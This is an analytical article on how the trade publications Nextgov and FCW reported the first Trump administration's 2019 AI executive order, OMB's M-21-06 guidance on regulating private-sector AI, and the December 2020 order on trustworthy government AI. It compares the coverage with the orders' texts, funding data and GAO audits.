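# Nextgov and FCW coverage of the first Trump administration's AI orders

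## The two publications and the February 2019 order on American leadership in AI

Nextgov and FCW are American trade publications about technology in the federal government, and they now appear together as Nextgov/FCW. Their readers are agency technology officials and the contractors who sell to them. They covered the first Trump administration's February 2019 executive order on artificial intelligence (AI), its guidance on regulating private companies' AI, its December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and then the first public inventories of those uses.

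FCW, short for Federal Computer Week, began as a print weekly in 1987, and Nextgov followed in 2008, according to Nextgov/FCW's page about itself. The two competed for 13 years. On August 31, 2021, GovExec (2021), which already owned Nextgov and had recently spun off from Atlantic Media, announced that it had bought FCW and several sister titles from 1105 Media. In May 2023, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) told readers in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* that the two would become a single publication within weeks. They date the purchase to September 2021, after GovExec had announced it. GovExec (2024) later combined the newsroom with that of Route Fifty, its title on state and local government.

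In February 2019, Nextgov and FCW were rival newsrooms with different owners. FCW's old stories are now on Nextgov's website, where FCW's report on the signing of the 2019 order appears under the Nextgov name.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds them until a later president changes it, but it cannot appropriate money, which is Congress's job. Within the White House, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' budgets, management and rules, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. OSTP drafted much of the 2019 order, according to Cornillie's Bloomberg Government report, *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*.

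### What the order required

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on February 11, 2019, and the Federal Register published the full text as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order created the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy with five principles. The United States was to drive technical breakthroughs in AI; develop technical standards and lower the barriers to testing and deploying AI safely; train workers; foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy; and promote an international environment that opens markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

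The order then gives agencies six objectives for carrying out the principles. Four follow the principles fairly closely: sustained investment in research, fewer barriers to using AI, standards that make systems harder to attack, and training for researchers and users. The fifth is better access to federal data, models and computing power, which the principles do not cover. The sixth is an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI against foreign adversaries.

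Most of the concrete assignments had dates, counted from the signing.

| Due | Who | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2019 (90 days) | OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models need better access or quality, and investigate what stands in the way |
| May 12, 2019 | Select Committee on AI | Recommend steps on AI education and the workforce |
| June 11, 2019 (120 days) | OMB | Update the guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code |
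| June 11, 2019 | National security adviser | Give the president the action plan on protecting the US advantage, which could be classified |
| August 10, 2019 (180 days) | All agencies | Consider how to improve the data that AI researchers most want |
| August 10, 2019 | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | Report to the president on cloud computing for federally funded AI research |
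| August 10, 2019 | OMB | Issue a memo on regulating AI, after publishing a draft for comment |
| August 10, 2019 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Issue a plan for the government's part in developing technical standards |
| 180 days after OMB's memo | Agencies with regulatory powers | Send OMB plans for following the memo |

Some directives had no deadline. Six agencies were to give AI work priority on their large computers, and agencies that make education grants were to favor AI within existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens.

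Section 4 of the order requires the heads of agencies that fund AI research to treat AI as a priority, "as appropriate" to their missions, when they draw up budgets for fiscal year 2020 and after. They must then budget an amount "that is appropriate for this prioritization", but the section specifies no sum, percentage or earlier level to exceed. Every year, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, agencies must identify for OMB and OSTP the programs that the priority covers and estimate the spending on each. Section 10 makes the whole order subject to the availability of appropriations.

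### FCW's story

FCW's online report, *Trump signs order to accelerate AI development*, is twelve short paragraphs long. It covers the five principles in shortened form, the NIST assignment, access to federal data and computing, and the workforce recommendations. It omits the deadlines and the annual spending reports. The dates were arguably the most useful part of the order for readers who would have to carry it out, or who hoped to sell to those who did. Cornillie counted 11 directives due within 90 to 180 days.

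Some of FCW's summaries are also imprecise. FCW described section 6 as a direction to agencies to craft "internal guidance for AI development", but the section requires OMB to advise agencies on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI across the economy. Readers would not have learned from the story that the order dealt with regulation, though the resulting guidance became one of the order's main products. FCW also reported that NIST would develop technical standards, when its assignment was to plan how the government should take part in developing them. The story mentioned a "select committee of experts", which was a committee of agency heads.

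FCW attributed the order to policymakers' fear that China would outspend the United States and erode its dominance of the technology market, but it named none of these policymakers. The order does not name China, but other reporters read it the same way. Axios' *Trump to lay out an AI plan* (2019) called it a move "aimed squarely" at China's rise, and Cornillie thought it was clearly a response to Beijing, which had pledged to multiply its AI research spending tenfold and lead the world by 2030. That reading seems right, given how often the order mentions strategic competitors and adversaries. Oddly, FCW left those passages out. Its version of the fifth principle includes support for American research and innovation but not the clause on keeping technology from rivals, and it omits the security action plan entirely. FCW cited the "2025 plan", a broad industrial policy, as evidence of Chinese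 ambition, while MuckRock's *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI* cited a closer match, China's national AI plan of July 2017.

The story also links the order to Trump's State of the Union speech a few days earlier. FCW reported that he listed four technologies in the speech, including AI, but the words it quoted, about investing in "cutting-edge industries of the future", don't name any.

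### The funding objection

FCW quoted one outside source, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. The Center thought the order would help the United States keep pace with China, but said an initiative meant to be "transformative" would have to do more than "reprogram existing funds". Reprogramming moves money from one purpose to another within a budget Congress has already set, so it can expand AI research only as fast as agencies are willing to cut something else. The Center wanted the administration to ask Congress for a significant increase in funding, limit regulation, speed up the government's own adoption of AI and overhaul worker training.

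Cornillie had a fuller version from the Center's director, Daniel Castro, who praised the order's priorities but warned against export restrictions on AI. Castro was the only critic in FCW's story, and he wanted more of the same policy and fewer rules.

Others were harsher about the lack of funding. In Brookings' *Assessing Trump’s artificial intelligence executive order*, Darrell West predicted that without additional funding for research, workforce and infrastructure the initiative "likely will fall flat". West added that agencies tend to pursue their own vision and not the White House's, so a call to coordinate needs some mechanism behind it. His point applies to section 4, which leaves each agency head to judge what amount is appropriate. Steve Harris of the contractor Dell EMC Federal told Cornillie that funding was critical but so was a mandate, because some agencies had not felt empowered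 to invest in AI. If Harris was right, the order could change agencies' behavior even without money.

FCW published no criticism from civil-liberties groups, but MuckRock quoted criticism from Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who wanted public comment on how agencies would pursue AI research. MuckRock wrongly described OMB's request for views on data as the order's only provision for direct public feedback. Section 6 also requires OMB to publish a draft of its regulatory memo for comment.

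### Three versions of one story

FCW's report ran in at least two other forms. GCN, a sister title on government technology, published it as *Trump launches AI leadership plan*, now on Route Fifty's site, with a note that FCW had posted it first. The GCN text includes two practical instructions that FCW's online story lacks. One requires agencies to improve their inventories of data and models so that outsiders can find and use them. The other lists the agencies that must give AI priority on their high-performance computers: Defense, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Energy, NASA and the National Science Foundation. FCW's print edition ran a shorter version, *Trump releases AI leadership plan* (Johnson, 2019), which includes the computing provision but not the one on inventories.

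The three texts also differ on a matter of substance. Online, FCW wrote that the order "makes AI dominance the official policy position of the United States". The word "dominance" appears nowhere in the order. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance" America's scientific, technological and economic "leadership position", and it pairs that with collaboration with allies. GCN and the print edition both have the order calling on the country to "continue its leadership", and they move "dominance" into a phrase about the global race that many experts expected. Someone evidently thought better of the original line. The online version still has it. (Official language has since caught up. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), a White House document from Trump's second term, gives "U.S. global dominance in AI" as an aim of federal research.)

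All three versions keep the other problem, the opening sentence, in which FCW reported that Trump had directed agencies "to invest more money and resources" in AI. Eight paragraphs later, the story says that the order includes no additional funding. Both statements could be true if agencies cut other work to pay for AI, but section 4 does not require them to do so. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the fact sheet issued with the order, used the verb "prioritize", as did the Associated Press (2019), which added the administration's comment that appropriating money was up to Congress. Federal News Network, a direct competitor of FCW, came closest to the text, reporting that the order provided no additional funding and told agencies to set aside whatever research money "is appropriate".

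"More" was also hard to verify because nobody had an official figure for what the government was already spending on AI. Outsiders could not have told whether an agency had complied with the order. Cornillie could offer only partial measures, such as a Pentagon request of about $1.9 billion for AI-related research and testing in fiscal 2019, and Bloomberg Government's own count of about $592 million in unclassified federal AI contracts in fiscal 2018.

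### What happened to the data provisions

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a one-year report on February 26, 2020, and Malone, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, relayed the administration's message that it had met critical milestones. The report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), partly supports this. NIST issued its standards plan in August 2019, the month it was due. But OMB's public request for views on federal data came out in July 2019, about two months late, and the regulatory memo, due in August 2019, was still a draft.

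The report gives little detail on the data itself. It lists obstacles to opening up federal data, including format, quality, scale, privacy, security and intellectual property, and refers to "many efforts" under way to overcome them. In its example, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Highway Administration were still researching privacy techniques that would let researchers use a highway dataset remotely. There was more to report on computing, including Energy Department supercomputers for cancer research and cloud programs at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

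### What happened to the money

The reporting requirement, which FCW had not mentioned, led to the first official count of nondefense agencies' requests for AI research funding, which totaled $973.5 million for fiscal 2020. According to Federal Budget IQ (2019), agencies had not collected this data for earlier years, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

A year after the order, the administration asked Congress for new money, as the Center for Data Innovation had recommended. Its fiscal 2021 budget proposed over $850 million for AI at the National Science Foundation alone, an increase of more than 70 percent, and OSTP described nondefense AI research as on a path to double by fiscal 2022.

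The figures in the first three rows below come from the *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, which NITRD, the government's coordinating program for computing research, set up in response to the order. The last three are sums of figures from the National Science and Technology Council's 2026 supplement. They exclude the Pentagon and its research agency, DARPA, to make them roughly comparable with the earlier nondefense totals.

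| Fiscal year | AI research outside the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| 2020, requested | $973.5 million |
| 2020, enacted | about $1.1 billion |
| 2021, requested | $1.5 billion |
| 2024, actual | about $3.1 billion |
| 2025, estimated | about $3.3 billion |
| 2026, requested | about $2.2 billion |

Even in 2020, the enacted amount was about 15 percent above the request, and by 2024 spending was far beyond the promised doubling. Changes in how AI spending is counted may explain some of the increase. Programs whose main purpose is not AI make up half of the 2024 total, compared with about two fifths of the 2021 request, and NIH accounts for most of that half. But counting changes alone are unlikely to explain a tripling, because spending on programs mainly about AI also grew, from a requested $912 million in 2021 to about $1.6 billion in 2024.

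The doubters were therefore right that the order brought no funds, but too pessimistic about funding overall. The growth came through budget requests and appropriations, the route the Center had urged. West's forecast applied only if there was no additional funding, and additional funding arrived, so the forecast was never tested. Without a figure from before 2020, it is impossible to establish how much of the increase the order caused. The order's clearest contribution was the count itself, which Congress made a legal requirement in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, as NITRD notes.

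Priority status also hasn't kept the total from falling in a president's budget. The 2026 request, including defense, is just over $2.8 billion, about a third below the 2025 estimate. The official explanation is that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests, and that agencies are looking for savings. Michael Kratsios, who co-signed the one-year report in 2020, now directs OSTP.

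## The guidance on regulating private-sector AI, January to November 2020

The 2019 order required OMB to issue a memo by August 2019 on how agencies should regulate AI, but OMB missed the deadline. It released a draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), on January 7, 2020, and a notice in the Federal Register (2020) opened a 60-day comment period that ended on March 13. In October, the work was nearly finished, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizing New Regulations For AI*. OMB issued the final memo, M-21-06, under the same title (Vought, 2020) on November 17, 2020, 15 months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. Both versions carry the name of Russell Vought, who ran OMB.

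Both versions instruct agencies that might regulate companies' AI, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Department of Transportation, but do not regulate any company's AI themselves. OMB had two ways of holding those agencies to its guidance. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews significant draft regulations before agencies issue them, would check rules on AI against ten principles. Each covered agency also had to send OMB a plan listing its legal powers over AI, the information it already collected from companies, the existing rules that hindered AI and any new rules it was considering. The order allowed 180 days for this, and OMB set the deadline at May 17, 2021.

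### The ten principles

| Principle | What agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Public trust | Promote reliable AI, because people won't adopt what they don't trust |
| Public participation | Let the public comment at every stage of making a rule |
| Scientific integrity and information quality | Use good evidence, and be open about an application's strengths and weaknesses |
| Risk assessment and management | Decide which risks are acceptable, without trying to remove them all |
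| Benefits and costs | Weigh the effects on the whole of society, and compare AI with whatever it would replace |
| Flexibility | Set standards for performance, not technical designs |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Consider whether AI would add to discrimination or reduce it |
| Disclosure and transparency | Consider whether people need to know that AI is in use, after checking whether existing rules are enough |
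| Safety and security | Encourage developers to build safe systems and protect them from attack |
| Interagency coordination | Share experience and keep AI policies consistent across the government |

Little of this was new. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, already directed agencies to weigh costs and benefits and to choose the option with the greatest net benefit. Vought acknowledged that the principles reflected "longstanding Federal regulatory principles and practices".

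### How a medical device rule would fare

Alex Engler described a suitable test case in Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* (December 2020). The FDA needs rules that keep AI medical devices safe while letting companies update them with new data. A hypothetical rule might require the makers of software that reads mammograms to seek approval for every update.

The FDA would start by identifying the problem and asking whether existing rules, the states or the companies could deal with it. It would then compare the software with current practice, in which radiologists also miss cancers. It would look at the kinds of mistakes as well as their number, since software may miss different tumors than a person would. Under the final memo, regulations "presumably should permit" the software if it lowers the overall risk.

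In the cost-benefit analysis, the FDA would then compare requiring approval of every update with alternatives, such as approving a company's updating procedure once or only requiring companies to report their changes. It would estimate the effects of each option in physical units, such as cancers caught early, and in dollars where possible. It would describe in words anything it couldn't count, such as an effect on privacy or dignity. Under the guidance, riskier products justify stricter treatment. For products that pose little risk, OMB suggests disclosure or consumer education.

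The FDA might still not write a rule. The final memo lists four alternatives: policy guidance for the sector, pilot programs that exempt some companies from existing rules while the agency gathers data, voluntary technical standards, and voluntary frameworks for managing risk. The agency may also do nothing if existing rules suffice or the costs of a new one would exceed its benefits.

If the FDA went ahead anyway, it would publish the proposal for comment, and OIRA would review it if it counted as significant. Engler notes that significant rules include those with an economic impact above $100 million and those that raise "novel legal or policy issues". Many AI rules would meet the second criterion even if their economic impact were smaller.

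### Nextgov's January story

Nextgov's *White House Proposes 'Light-Touch Regulatory Approach' for Artificial Intelligence* came out the same week as the draft and drew on a call with reporters and a Bloomberg opinion piece. It is much fuller than FCW's report on the 2019 order. It gives all ten principles, as deputy US chief technology officer Lynne Parker outlined them, and covers OIRA's role, the 60-day comment period and the 180 days for agency plans. It is detailed enough that an official who had to produce one of those plans could have worked from it.

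Nextgov also reported twice that the guidance did not cover the government's own AI, which matches the draft. The second time, it gave the expanding federal use of facial recognition as an example.

The sourcing is weaker, because everyone Nextgov quoted worked for the administration. It named Parker and Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, but attributed most of the quotations to "an official" or "insiders". Nobody outside the government assessed the draft, although it already contained much of what Engler objected to in December, including the sentence that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues".

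Nextgov also made the guidance sound firmer than it was. It reported that the memo "requires" risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses before any regulatory action, but the draft mostly uses "should". Nextgov omitted what may have been the most interesting passage for companies facing different AI rules in different states. In that passage, OMB told agencies that they could sometimes use their authority to address state laws that were "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" and stood in the way of a national market.

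### Whom the guidance bound

One of the unnamed officials told Nextgov that the guidance was "the first actually binding document created by any country in the world". An official said that OIRA would decide whether proposed rules followed the guidance, and that agencies would "be bound to these principles through that process".

In practice, the guidance could stop an agency from regulating too much but could not make it regulate. OIRA review does constrain agencies, and Engler describes it as having acted at times as a "gatekeeper", but it applies only when an agency wants to issue a significant rule. An agency that decides against regulating has nothing to submit, and companies have no obligations to OIRA either way. Most of the wording is also advisory. Agencies "should take into consideration" the principles, as far as the law permits, and one of the few things they "must" do is avoid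 actions that "needlessly hamper" AI innovation.

The claim to be first is also doubtful. The European Union's data protection law, which binds companies directly, had restricted fully automated decisions about individuals since 2018. Canada had a mandatory directive on automated decisions in 2019, though only for its own federal departments. Perhaps the official meant the first binding instructions to regulators about AI in particular, which is a much narrower claim. Nextgov published some version of the "first" claim four times without testing it.

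Nextgov also reported that the guidelines did not apply directly to independent agencies, while all others "must oblige". Independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, are partly insulated by law from presidential control. Nextgov's statement was consistent with the draft, which does not mention such agencies, but not with the final memo, which OMB directed to all executive branch agencies, "including independent regulatory agencies".

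The change mattered less than it might seem, because independent regulatory agencies did not have to send their draft rules to OIRA in 2020. The guidance now addressed them, but its main enforcement mechanism, OIRA review, still did not apply to them.

### What changed in the final memo

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020) that the final guidance reaffirmed the administration's light-touch approach. That is a fair summary, although some edits to the draft favored a lighter touch and others favored a heavier one.

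Several changes in the final version made more room for regulation. Vought now accepted that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" could help American companies compete. The draft had suggested that holding back from new rules "may be appropriate", and the final version added "in some cases". It also added reasons why rules might be needed, such as protecting privacy or people's ability to make their own informed decisions. Disclosure should now help laypeople understand how an application works and experts understand how it reached a given decision. Agencies that rely on industry standards must make sure that doing so doesn't entrench companies that already dominate a market. Another law firm, Wiley, wrote in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* that the guidance might open the way to targeted regulation.

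Other edits favored developers. OMB added a presumption that regulations should permit any AI application that lowers risk. In the flexibility principle, it replaced a line about adapting to rapid changes in AI with one against mandates on companies "that would harm innovation". Agencies now had to state a clear public need when proposing to regulate. OMB also dropped a reminder that the data used to train a system must be good enough for its intended use.

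The draft memo excluded "strong" or "general" AI, meaning systems that could match people across many kinds of task. The final version dropped that exclusion but kept the focus on "narrow" AI for specialized tasks. The "narrow" label fits the AI of 2020 better than the general-purpose models that came later.

Agencies also had to post their plans on their websites. Under the draft, they would only have submitted them to OMB. The posting requirement later allowed outsiders to check which agencies had complied.

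FedScoop, a competitor of Nextgov and FCW, covered the final memo in *'Avoid a precautionary approach' when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies*. Web searches turn up no Nextgov or FCW story on it, though either outlet may have run one.

### The argument over precaution

FedScoop's headline focused on the central dispute, which was over precautionary regulation. Vought ordered agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard", arguing that society would lose AI's benefits and the country might lose its lead. The administration had made the same case in January, when it promised in a statement quoted by Federal News Network that regulatory clarity would remove barriers to innovation and lead to advances in health care and transportation.

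It makes sense to compare a new AI system with the one it replaces. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, a rule that keeps them off the road until they never crash will lead to more deaths. The comparison is harder when AI does something that nobody did before, such as monitoring a whole workforce continuously. For cases with no existing system, the memo adds only that agencies should also evaluate the risks and costs of *not* using the AI. The memo also presumes that companies wouldn't invest heavily in AI unless it had "significant economic potential". That may well be true, but a product that is profitable for its maker can still be bad for the people it is used on.

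Engler approved of the document's decision to leave government AI to separate guidance, treat each sector differently and concentrate on the riskiest systems. He also thought the ten principles were consistent with what leading experts in AI ethics recommend, but he objected to how OMB used them. As he read it, the document made the principles a checklist for agencies to work through before they could make any new rule, and surrounded them with text on the promise of AI and the removal of barriers, with no comparable account of the harms. He wrote that AI can systematize discrimination, shift power away from consumers and front-line workers, and make decisions harder to understand and so harder to challenge in court.

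He listed work that agencies already needed to do. The Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would have to look at algorithms in pay, workplace safety and hiring, and Health and Human Services would have to enforce discrimination law where algorithms allocate care. He also doubted that OIRA's small staff had the expertise to judge such rules well.

Engler was right about the emphasis, even though the final text includes more about harms than the draft did. The clearest evidence is the agency AI plans, in which OMB asked each agency to report existing rules that inhibit AI but did not ask about harms that existing rules fail to cover.

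Still, Engler thought the plans might be the memo's most valuable contribution. They were due four months into Joe Biden's presidency, and he hoped new appointees would use them to start building sensible regulation.

### The missing plans

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined 41 agencies that were probably required to produce plans. By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, 36 of them (88 percent) had not published one.

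The five that had were Energy, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Energy wrote "None" in every section. USAID identified no powers over AI and no planned rules. Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions.

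The 88 percent figure is the share of agencies without a published plan, so it would include any agency that sent OMB a plan but didn't post it. The total of 41 agencies is an estimate, because neither the order nor the memo named the agencies covered. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the Select Committee on AI, the interagency body responsible for deciding which agencies were covered, but got no answer. They included 19 independent regulatory agencies, none of which had published a plan. Excluding those 19, the share without a published plan is still 77 percent.

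The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, explained in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) why the list was so hard to get. OSTP had designated 14 of the 23 agencies GAO reviewed as covered by the order but had not told them. OSTP officials thought that agencies with members on the Select Committee should have known, but some did not. The EPA and USAID, which had both published plans, were not among the 14.

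GAO then counted only the six covered agencies that reported having regulatory powers over AI, and found plans at two of them, Health and Human Services and Justice. Of the other four, Agriculture explained that its AI work was mostly internal research, Interior cited a lack of resources, Homeland Security had set up a working group, and Transportation's plan was under review. Energy, Veterans Affairs, the EPA and USAID told GAO that they had no regulatory powers over AI, so four of the five agencies that had published plans may not have been required to.

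On the January 2020 call that Nextgov covered, officials said the principles would matter for the FDA's device approvals and the Transportation Department's rules on automated vehicles and drones. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, wrote the fullest plan, but the Transportation Department did not submit its own until April 2024, almost three years late, according to GAO.

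GAO recommended that OSTP tell agencies which of them the memo covers. FedScoop reported that OSTP refused, pointing to the 2019 order, which calls for the designation but doesn't mention announcing it. Agriculture, Interior and Homeland Security promised to act by the end of 2024. None of the three had carried out GAO's recommendations as of July 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

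M-21-06 appears to have remained in effect despite the indifference. GAO included it in that 2025 review of current federal AI requirements, alongside the 2019 order. By then OMB had replaced its 2024 memos on the government's own use and purchasing of AI, but GAO recorded no replacement for the memo on regulating private companies' AI.

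## The December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government

M-21-06 dealt with companies' AI and left the government's own to a separate document. Trump signed that document 16 days later, on December 3, 2020. Executive Order 13960, which the Federal Register (2020) published in full, sets nine principles for agencies that design, develop, buy or use AI:

- **Lawful:** respect the Constitution, the law and "our Nation's values", including privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
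- **Purposeful:** look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks".
- **Accurate:** use AI only for the kinds of task it was trained for, and make sure it works.
- **Safe:** protect it against weaknesses and deliberate manipulation.
- **Understandable:** make sure that experts, users and others can follow what it does, as appropriate.
- **Traceable:** assign clear roles to people, and document the system's inputs and outputs.
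- **Monitored:** test it regularly, and keep a way to switch it off.
- **Transparent:** disclose relevant information to Congress and the public, within the limits of privacy and secrecy.
- **Accountable:** audit the safeguards, and train the staff responsible.

The order requires agencies to "seek opportunities" to use AI where the benefits are much greater than the risks, but it doesn't expressly forbid other uses. Several principles apply only "as appropriate" or "to the extent practicable", and nobody can sue an agency under the order for ignoring them.

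The order's nine principles do not include fairness. The omission is odd because M-21-06 had just told regulators to consider fairness in companies' AI. It was also unusual for the time. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) cites a survey of 84 sets of AI principles from 2019, more than half of which included fairness. The order's mention of civil rights covers discrimination that is already illegal, but not every system that serves some groups worse than others.

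### Who was covered

The order applied to most civilian agencies. It excluded the Defense Department, agencies and offices that work wholly within the Intelligence Community and, through a cross-reference to another law, independent regulatory agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had just received OMB's advice on regulating companies' AI but did not have to apply the order's nine principles to its own AI.

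Even at covered agencies, the order excluded research and development, AI embedded in "common commercial products" such as word processors and map navigation, and AI in defense or national security systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted their own principles earlier in 2020.

The national security exclusion is broad. It uses a definition from federal law but adds "or as determined by the agency", so a civilian department could apparently exempt one of its own systems. When OMB later drafted guidance on agencies' AI, commenters asked it to change similar national security limits. OMB (2024) declined, saying that agencies should not designate systems this way "lightly" and that federal law restricts the grounds for doing so. This reply is only partly reassuring about the 2020 order, because the order let agencies make their own determination as well as use the legal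 definition.

### The assignments

OMB had 180 days to post a roadmap of the policy guidance it intended to write or revise, with a schedule for public comment where appropriate. The law firm Wiley's *Administration Releases New Executive Order Directing Federal Agencies on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2020) gave the deadline as June 1, 2021.

The CIO Council, the body of federal chief information officers, had 60 days to issue instructions for the AI use case inventories, which were lists of agencies' current and planned uses of AI. Agencies then had 180 days to compile their first inventory. Once it was complete, they had 60 days to share it with other agencies and 120 days to publish it. They could leave out classified and sensitive uses.

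The order required the General Services Administration to create an AI track within the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a program that brings outside specialists into agencies for a limited period. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, had 45 days to list the programs that rotate employees between agencies and work out how those programs could spread AI skills.

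Only three of the order's deadlines fell before Joe Biden took office on January 20, 2021, which left almost all the other work to the new administration. The three deadlines were for OPM's list, a list of interagency groups that agencies could join, and the naming of an official at each agency to coordinate the work.

### Nextgov's analysis

*What Trump's Order on Trustworthy AI Might Mean for Agencies* is better reported than Nextgov's January story on the draft of M-21-06. It lists all nine principles and all three excluded kinds of AI, and it quotes two people from outside the government who don't entirely agree. Searches found no FCW report on the order, though FCW may have published one.

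Lynne Parker of OSTP spoke for the administration, calling the order a "truly historic" and "first-ever framework". John Larson, a senior vice president at the contractor Booz Allen, liked the principles but asked, "How do you operationalize those?" Nextgov identified his job but did not mention that his firm sells agencies this kind of help and might gain business from the order. Alex Engler of Brookings was skeptical.

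Larson thought the order's main value was consistency. He saw "economies of scale" in working out an approach to AI once instead of having each agency repeat the work. Nextgov reported his point as applying to "all agencies", although its opening sentence had correctly said "most".

Nextgov did not quote anyone from OMB, the agencies that would have to carry out the order, or any civil-rights or privacy group. Federal News Network did quote Senator Rob Portman, who said the order met some of the goals of his AI in Government Act. That bill became law later that month and separately required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI.

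The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published a one-paragraph notice, *President Issues Executive Order Regulating Some Government Uses of AI* (2020). As its title suggests, the notice drew attention to the order's limits. In it, EPIC recalled that it had urged OMB to base AI policy on a different document, the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence. EPIC offered little criticism of the order, but it reported that the inventories would be public, which Nextgov did not.

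Nextgov reported that agencies must "share catalogs of deployments" but did not mention that the order also required them to publish their inventories. The White House's summary of the order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, also left this out, mentioning only that agencies would share inventories with each other. Publication was probably the most useful part of the order for anyone outside the government. In *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency* (2022), EPIC's counsel Ben Winters credited the order with "concrete requirements" on transparency.

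### Fix or retire

Nextgov made its most serious error when it reported that agencies had 120 days after identifying their AI to "retire AI applications" that did not comply with the order. Section 5 requires agencies to write plans "either to achieve consistency with this order" or to retire the applications that fall short. Nextgov quoted the order accurately but started the quotation immediately after the words "or to", which left out the first option.

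Agencies had 120 days to write the plan and get their responsible official to approve it. They then had to "strive to implement" it within another 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". An agency could therefore take most of a year to repair a faulty system and comply fully without retiring anything.

Engler told Nextgov that he didn't expect "a rash of retired AI systems". Under the actual rule, few retirements could mean that agencies had disobeyed, fixed their systems, or found nothing wrong with them. The shortened quotation makes his comment look like a prediction that agencies would disobey.

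Federal News Network reported that applications must either meet the principles or be retired. But it too treated the deadline for the plan as the deadline for finishing the work.

### Commercial products and borrowed experts

Engler and Larson both thought it reasonable for the order to exclude research. Larson argued that a laboratory is a controlled setting, and that rules mattered where agencies had real difficulty, in moving AI from pilot projects into everyday use.

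Engler was less comfortable with the exclusion for commercial products. Although he didn't think anyone needed to audit Google Maps, he worried that agencies might buy software they ought to develop themselves if the rules applied only to software built by the government.

The order partly answers this objection, which Nextgov could have pointed out. Section 9 expressly covers AI that outside companies develop for agencies, AI embedded in other systems, and the purchase of AI applications. An agency that commissioned a fraud detection system from a contractor would still have to follow the principles. The exemption is for AI inside common products, but the order does not define "common", and the examples are out of date. In 2020, a word processor might have used AI to correct grammar, but now it may draft the letter that denies someone's claim.

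Engler called the Innovation Fellows a good program but saw an "overreliance" on fellowships and "tours of duty". He argued that agencies used them to get around a federal hiring process that deters technical workers and is bad at identifying good ones. Short fellowships do not fix that process. Larson put more weight on training existing staff, because officials who don't know what AI can do won't think of using it.

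Federal News Network discussed the order alongside larger proposals from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body. The commission wanted a digital service academy, whose graduates would have to work for the government for five years, and a reserve corps of experts who would serve at least 38 days a year.

Later delays support Engler's criticism. OPM was late with even the modest step of listing rotation programs. The list was due in January 2021, but according to GAO, OPM asked agencies for the information in June 2023 and published the list in February 2024. Work on permanent hiring also lagged. In May 2024, OPM had still not created or updated a civil service job category for AI work, a step that the AI in Government Act required.

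### The comparison with Canada

In January 2020, Nextgov had repeated an official's claim to a world first without testing it. This time it let Engler respond. On rules for the government's own AI, he said, "the U.S. is chasing others", especially Canada. (Parker had only claimed a first for the United States, so they may both have been right.)

Nextgov reported that Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires systems developed or bought after April 1, 2020 to first go through an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Friedler and Selbst explain how the assessment works, which Nextgov did not.

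Suppose a Canadian department wants software to help decide who gets a disability benefit. Officials fill in a questionnaire about the stakes, the area of life affected, what the software can do, and how easily the department could reverse a wrong decision. Most answers add to a risk score, but explanations entered in text boxes don't count. On two further pages, officials describe what the department is doing to reduce the risk, and good answers lower the score.

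The score places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review, public notice, human oversight, explanation and staff training. An assistant deputy minister can approve a system at the lowest two levels, the head of the department must approve one at the third, and the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve one at the fourth. The department then publishes the assessment.

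An American agency buying the same software in 2021 would have been subject to the nine principles and would have had to document the system, test it regularly and list it in the inventory. But the order had no risk levels, so the principles applied equally to benefit decisions and to a tool for sorting email. It also didn't require anyone to approve the system before use, or the agency to tell applicants about it.

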